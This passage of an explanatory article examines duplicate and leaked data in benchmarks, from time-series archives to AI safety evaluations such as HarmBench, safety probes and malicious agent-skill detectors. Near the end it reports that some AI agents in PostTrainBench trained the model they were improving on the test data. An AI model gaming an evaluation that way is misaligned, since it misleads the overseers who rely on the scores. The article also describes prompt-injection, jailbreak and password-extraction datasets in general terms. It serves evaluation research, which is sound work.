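| ToeSegmentation1 | 4 of 228 | 1.8% | 1.000 | 0.960 | +0.1 |
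| InlineSkate | 6 of 550 | 1.1% | 1.000 | 0.471 | +0.6 |
| FreezerSmallTrain | 27 of 2,850 | 0.9% | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.0 |
| PLAID | 5 of 537 | 0.9% | 1.000 | 0.930 | +0.1 |
| ShapesAll | 2 of 600 | 0.3% | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.0 |
| SwedishLeaf | 2 of 625 | 0.3% | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.0 |
| Strawberry | 1 of 370 | 0.3% | 0.000 | 0.986 | −0.3 |
| MedicalImages | 1 of 760 | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.0 |
| FaceAll | 1 of 1,690 | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.806 | 0.0 |
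| MixedShapesRegularTrain | 1 of 2,425 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.0 |
| FreezerRegularTrain | 1 of 2,850 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0 |

PowerCons has the highest share of copies, but they barely affect its score because MiniRocket gets almost everything else right too. The gap between the two accuracies is less than 0.05 in seven of the 17 datasets. Swelam and colleagues describe it as large, which is true of Crop and InlineSkate. Only Crop and the two Worms datasets gain more than one point overall. The two harms can also combine, as in the Worms datasets, which come from the same recordings and probably contain the same ten leaked series.

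The largest gain is on PEMS-SF, a dataset in UEA, a companion archive for series with several channels. Of its 173 test series, 79 have copies in the training set. MiniRocket classifies all 79 correctly but only 68.1% of the others, so the copies raise its overall accuracy by nearly 15 points.

Duplicates don't always raise a score. In ElectricDevices and Strawberry, accuracy is lower on the copies because some identical series have different labels. Strawberry's single match has one label in the training set and another in the test set, so a classifier that predicts the training label gets it wrong. ElectricDevices has 54 groups of identical series with conflicting labels, much like the mixed groups of images in MaleX.

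In 24 more datasets, Swelam and colleagues found no exact matches between the training and test sets, but the two sets shared a source in a way that undermines the test. Wafer, for example, contains readings from six sensors for each silicon wafer in a factory. The archive treats the six as separate series, and 690 wafers have series in both sets. Comparing hashes doesn't detect this kind of overlap or the near copies in Yoga, whose series come from video frames of two actors. None of Yoga's test frames is identical to a training frame, but every training frame has a close counterpart in the test set.

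The audit marks another 65 datasets "unclear". HandOutlines, for instance, contains outlines from X-rays of hands, but nobody recorded which outlines came from the same patient. The 41 datasets with known problems are therefore a minimum. Of the remaining 22, seven keep the relevant sources apart, seven use different periods of the same continuing process, and eight are synthetic.

All these checks compare a dataset's test set with its own training set. When a model trains on several datasets, the test set should be compared with all of them, because a test item can leak from a dataset with another name, just as benchmark problems entered Caco-1.3M from its sources. For example, GesturePebbleZ2 passes the UCR audit, but also training a model on GesturePebbleZ1 would expose it to gestures from the Z2 test set.

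## Why safety evaluations need provenance audits

A safety evaluation usually supports the claim that a language model refuses harmful requests or that a separate classifier catches them. That claim extends to requests nobody has tried yet, but the test set is only a sample. If duplicate data makes the sample misleading, developers may release a model with weaker safeguards than they think it has.

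One common measure is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests, define it for a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are N attempts to get the behaviour, f(xᵢ) is the model's response to one attempt, and c is 1 if a classifier judges that the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not.

Suppose testers try 200 harmful requests once each and 12 succeed, for an attack success rate of 6%. If the developers had already trained the model to refuse 150 of those requests, and all 12 successes came from the other 50, the success rate on new requests would be 24%.

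Evaluators also risk double counting, because low attack success rates on three benchmarks are only one piece of evidence if the benchmarks contain the same requests.

### From AdvBench to HarmBench

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, lists more than 2,600 citations for it. Andy Zou, the first author of the AdvBench paper, is also an author of HarmBench (2024).

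HarmBench has 510 entries, of which 400 are text and 110 combine text with an image. Mazeika and colleagues call 200 of the text entries "standard behaviors", meaning short requests that need no further context. They modelled these on existing datasets, including AdvBench and the requests from a 2023 competition called TDC. They also used GPT-4 to summarise four companies' acceptable use policies, and several of the researchers then wrote behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide.

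An auditor could therefore draw an arrow from AdvBench to HarmBench in a lineage graph, but couldn't tell from the description how many of the 200 requests are close to something in AdvBench. A request "modeled after" another could be a light rewording of it or a new request on the same subject, so the auditor would have to compare the texts.

Mazeika and colleagues divided HarmBench into 100 validation entries and 410 test entries, and they forbid anyone to tune an attack or a defence on the test entries or on semantically identical ones. A developer who trains a model to refuse everything in AdvBench could break this rule without opening a HarmBench file. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the overlap if the requests were worded differently.

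### A training pool with 31 sources

AdvBench and HarmBench have since become training data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) wanted to predict a probe's accuracy from the size of the language model and the number of labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations to detect, for example, a harmful request. The study required far more examples than most public datasets contain, so Wu and Wei built six new datasets with up to a million examples each.

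One of these, General harm, began with a pool of 69,454 requests from 13 public sources. Almost 70% came from WildJailbreak. The benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied 504, 372 and 97 requests, respectively. Wu and Wei later extended the collection to 183,660 distinct requests from 31 sources. These sources represent 26 datasets, because five datasets each supplied two sources. BeaverTails, for instance, counts as two sources because they drew requests from it twice.

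Wu and Wei report that they removed duplicates from every source. For 14 sources, they describe the method, which compared requests across all 14 and ignored capitalization. They no longer have the collection script for the other 17, which include AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The pool omits 16 of AdvBench's 520 requests and 28 of HarmBench's 400 text entries, but requests also had to pass filters for length and content, so the published counts don't show how many of the missing requests were duplicates.

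Removing exact duplicates leaves reworded ones in place. The collection includes PolyGuardMix and WildGuardMix, whose names suggest they are worth checking for overlap, as are the two editions of AEGIS.

Wu and Wei then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each request as a real person might type it. Claude also wrote a harmless twin for each rewritten request, reusing as many of its words as possible. This produced 522,671 pairs, of which 474,445 have a known starting request in the pool. On average, each starting request therefore led to at least 2.6 pairs.

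When Wu and Wei divided General harm into training and test data, they kept both members of each pair together. They applied this rule to pairs rather than starting requests, so one rewrite of an AdvBench request could be in the training data and another in the test data. Up to about 96% of the pairs are available for training, so if the researchers assigned pairs at random, nearly every test pair whose request also produced other pairs would have at least one of them in the training data.

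The harmless twins limit the damage. A probe gains little from memorising a request's subject, because the harmful version and its twin share that subject and have opposite labels. But two rewrites of the same request may also share the words that make it harmful, and memorising those words would help the probe. An auditor could measure the effect by keeping all pairs from one starting request on the same side of the train-test split and retraining the probes.

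The six datasets also share sources. The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets place the General harm pairs inside other text, and the sycophancy dataset reuses the facts from the truth dataset. The sixth dataset, on policy violations, draws on four moderation datasets, all among the 31 sources of General harm. Wu and Wei found that the same two laws describe probe error on all six tasks. The shared sources make this weaker evidence than six independent confirmations, although the tasks test for different things. Wu and Wei also tested the laws on 20 models from five families.

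A probe trained on General harm should not be tested on AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, because General harm includes requests drawn from them. A search for matching text probably wouldn't reveal the overlap, since Claude reworded the requests. The record of where each pair came from does reveal it, and Wu and Wei publish a count of pairs for every source. But the record has no starting request for 31,005 pairs. Another 17,221 have one that isn't in the pool, and Wu and Wei could trace only 3,805 of those to a public source. About 8% of the pairs therefore have no known public origin.

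### The same malicious skills in several datasets

Researchers have directly measured the overlap between sources of one type of safety data, malicious agent skills. An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to teach a language-model agent a new task. A malicious skill may, for example, steal passwords. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections into one benchmark for programs that detect malicious skills. Eleven of the collections contained malicious skills that met the paper's criteria, 8,414 records in total.

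Wang and colleagues compared SHA-256 hashes of the records, first as stored and then after normalising line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines. The 8,414 records had 7,562 distinct exact hashes and 7,539 distinct normalised hashes. Of these, 105 exact hashes and 119 normalised hashes occurred in more than one source.

Most pairs of sources had nothing in common. Of the 55 possible pairs, 13 shared at least one normalised hash. These five show how uneven the overlap can be:

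| Source A | Source B | Normalised hashes in both | Share of A's records | Share of B's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skill Malware | MalSkillBench | 90 | 72.58% | 15.14% |
| Agent Skill Malware | SkillTrustBench | 68 | 54.84% | 2.38% |
| SkillLeakBench | MalSkillBench | 21 | 35.44% | 0.79% |
| ATR Skill Security | MalSkillBench | 8 | 28.13% | 0.35% |
| SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench | 78 | 2.72% | 14.63% |

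Agent Skill Malware has 124 distinct malicious records, and 90 of them are also in MalSkillBench. Reporting results on both as separate tests would count those 90 records twice. The three largest sources in the table are these two and a third that shares 68 records with Agent Skill Malware. Because 90 and 68 add up to 34 more than 124, at least 34 records must be in all three.

The 15.14% overlap for MalSkillBench is correct, but it counts repeated records. About 597 of the source's 3,944 records overlap, and those 597 contain only 90 distinct skills. If each distinct skill is counted once, the overlap is 90 out of 3,430, or 2.6%.

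Of the 90 matches between Agent Skill Malware and MalSkillBench, 69 were exact and 21 appeared only after normalisation. An auditor who compared only the stored text would have put the overlap at 56% of Agent Skill Malware instead of 73%.

Wang and colleagues decline to conclude which source came from which, or whether the same people were behind the matching skills. Given their evidence, this is right, because the two teams could have collected the same skills independently. MalSkillBench includes skills that its creators found in public use, and Agent Skill Malware consists of such skills.

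None of the 55 pairs is a single dataset under two names. The highest Jaccard similarity between any two sources, calculated from the published counts, is about 5.5%, for SkillLeakBench and ATR Skill Security, which share five skills. Agent Skill Malware comes closest to being a subset of another source, MalSkillBench, but 34 of its records are missing there. These comparisons cover only malicious records, because the overlap table leaves out the harmless ones.

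Hashes can't detect every relationship between sources, so Wang and colleagues also grouped skills that had the same structure but different names, web addresses or other details. They scored the similarity of each pair of skills, giving the most weight (36%) to the Jaccard similarity of three-word pieces, and connected pairs that scored at least 0.68. SkillHarm and SkillSafetyBench share no hashes, but 42% of SkillHarm's distinct skills and 63% of SkillSafetyBench's belong to groups that include both sources. Boilerplate could explain some of this overlap, so it is weaker evidence of a connection than matching hashes.

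The audit also found 34 skills labeled malicious in one record and harmless in another. Wang and colleagues left them out of the main benchmark instead of deciding which label was right. The final version has 9,740 distinct skills, of which 7,505 are malicious.

### Leaving a whole dataset out of training

Even without copies, a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a test item came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can matter for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin trained probes on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contain harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safety training, others contain instructions hidden in emails or other material that an agent reads, and several contain only ordinary prompts.

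Researchers usually test such a classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. The training data then contains many prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt.

Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing. For each dataset, he trained a probe on all the others and tested it only on that dataset. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

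The probe's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. This means the probe ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one about 4 times in 1,000 in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second. The AUC also fell on three other models, by 8 to 17 percentage points.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy with and without the rest of the same dataset in training:

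| Dataset | Accuracy with its training data included | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different sets of prompts, so a difference of one or two points may mean little, but the four large differences are hard to explain that way.

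One likely cause is the make-up of the benchmark. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts, but this changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. He tried seven standard remedies, and none closed it.

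### When a copy stays in the training data

Leave-one-dataset-out testing depends on knowing what counts as one dataset. The researcher removes the data stored under one name from the training pool, but if the same prompts are also there under another name, the probe still trains on them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier catches 60% of malicious prompts it hasn't seen and 99% of those it has. A researcher leaves out a dataset of 500 malicious prompts, and a share d of them remains in training under another name. By the formula for leakage, the classifier will catch this percentage of the dataset:

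| Share still in training, d | Prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 73% | 88% |
| 100% | 99% |

The third row has about the same overlap as Agent Skill Malware and MalSkillBench. In the last row, the researcher would report near-perfect performance on a "completely unseen" dataset, even though the classifier had trained on every prompt in it.

Fomin dealt with one such relation in advance. Two of his datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to extract a secret password, and he gave them the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). He merged Gandalf's 114 prompts into Mosscap, so leaving out one always leaves out the other. His results for left-out datasets therefore cover 17 datasets rather than 18.

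He also looked for duplicates across datasets by comparing embeddings of the text and the model's activations. He reports that 10.5% of the prompts exactly duplicated a prompt in another dataset. All of these were harmless, and most were common instructions or email headers, so exact copies probably did not inflate the detection rates for his malicious datasets.

Fomin concludes from this check that cross-validation allows some leakage that leave-one-dataset-out testing removes. That is true for copies within a dataset, but leave-one-dataset-out testing leaks more when the copies are in different datasets. If a prompt has one copy in another dataset, five-fold cross-validation puts that copy in the training data about four times out of five. Leave-one-dataset-out testing always does, because it removes only the dataset being tested.

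In this case, the mistake makes little difference. The duplicates are all in harmless datasets, and the probe did well on most of those, scoring 99.6% accuracy on one and 98.0% on another. Removing the copies could lower the scores on left-out datasets only a little. Fomin expects that removing duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between the two kinds of test, which fits this explanation better than his own.

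A related dataset can also help without containing any copies. AdvBench and HarmBench may be an example. When Fomin left out one of them at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their harmful requests. When he left out both, it caught 44.6%. In the same comparison, the probe's score fell by no more than four points on any of the other three categories of data.

The drop shows that training the probe on either dataset helped it with the other, but not that their shared lineage was the reason. They are the only two datasets made up entirely of direct harmful requests, so leaving both out also removes the main examples of that type of prompt. Two unrelated sets of harmful requests might have produced just as large a drop. To separate the explanations, a researcher could leave out HarmBench and only the AdvBench requests that resemble HarmBench entries.

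Two benchmarks that share an ancestor aren't necessarily interchangeable. When Fomin left AdvBench out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of it, but it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench even with AdvBench in training.

Wang and colleagues handled copies more directly, by removing eight skills that appeared on both sides of the split before holding three of their sources out of training. Their best text classifier had a macro-F1 (1 is perfect, and both classes count equally) of 0.932 on a random split but only 0.665 on the held-out sources. On those sources, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

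Dropping the eight skills removed the identical copies but left similar ones. SkillHarm was among the held-out sources, while SkillSafetyBench, which shares many of its structures, stayed in training. This overlap could have helped the classifier catch malicious skills. The effect may be small, because in a separate test, keeping every group of similar malicious skills on one side of the split lowered the score only from 0.932 to 0.916.

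A researcher who wants to leave out a whole dataset should therefore first identify the datasets related to it. Removing only the matching records from those datasets keeps more training data but depends on the matching method. Leaving out all the related datasets is safer when the records may have been reworded, but it can also remove material unrelated to the test.

### What a pinned revision secures

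Researchers often rerun a safety evaluation, for example to compare a new model with an old one. They can give both models the same test by pinning a revision, which means specifying a fixed version identifier so that every run loads the same stored data. Wang and colleagues pinned a revision of each of their 13 sources, and their notes show why this is necessary.

The paper on Skill-Inject, one of the sources, describes 202 test cases, but the revision that Wang and colleagues pinned contains 319. Two laboratories could therefore both report results on "Skill-Inject" after using different tests. The documentation for Agent Skill Malware lists 350 records, but the pinned revision has 347. The SkillTrojan paper describes more than 3,000 skills, but the public repository contains only three of them.

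Safety data can also be too dangerous to publish in full. Five of the 9,740 skills in Wang and colleagues' benchmark contain login details, so the public version edits the text of those skills. Anyone who reruns the evaluation from the public files will have the exact input for the other 9,735. Because the researchers disclose the edits, readers can tell why a hash doesn't match.

Many safety benchmarks get little maintenance. Of the 195 in Solanke's catalogue, he classes 137 as having stale GitHub repositories and 96 as having stale Hugging Face datasets. "Stale" normally means not updated for a long time. Unchanged data can help someone who reruns a test, but if an auditor finds duplicates or wrong labels, there may be nobody to correct them or warn other users.

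The catalogue can't show how many of its 195 benchmarks are independent. Solanke records details of each benchmark, including its size, licence, metrics and method of creation, but has no separate entry for the datasets it came from or overlaps with. The catalogue would therefore count two benchmarks with the same requests as separate.

Evaluations that use the same data can still differ in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model generates during the test could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers set different limits on this number, so their results weren't comparable even when the requests were the same. HarmBench fixes the limit at 512 tokens.

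The scoring method can change too. Solanke gives the example of three benchmarks that each report a "safety score". One measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another how safe its answers are for a particular user, and the third how safe its medical answers are. Anyone rerunning an evaluation should therefore record the versions of the data, the scoring code, and any model used as a judge.

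A second laboratory that repeats a safety evaluation under the same conditions should get nearly the same score as the first. But if a third of the test requests were in the model's training data, both laboratories will get the same inflated score. Their agreement is good evidence that the first laboratory reported its result correctly, but not that the model would refuse a new request.

Whether a test set is independent depends on what the model trained on, and pinning a revision fixes only the test set. HarmBench could stay byte-for-byte identical and still become an unfair test of a new probe if the probe's developers had trained it on Wu and Wei's rewritten requests. An AI agent can also spoil a test on its own. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve another model with limited computing power, and Solanke reports that some of them trained that model on the test data.

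Each new model therefore needs a new comparison between its training data and the pinned test set. Developers who can't publish their training data could still run the comparison themselves and report the number of matches, the method, and how well the method detects reworded copies.
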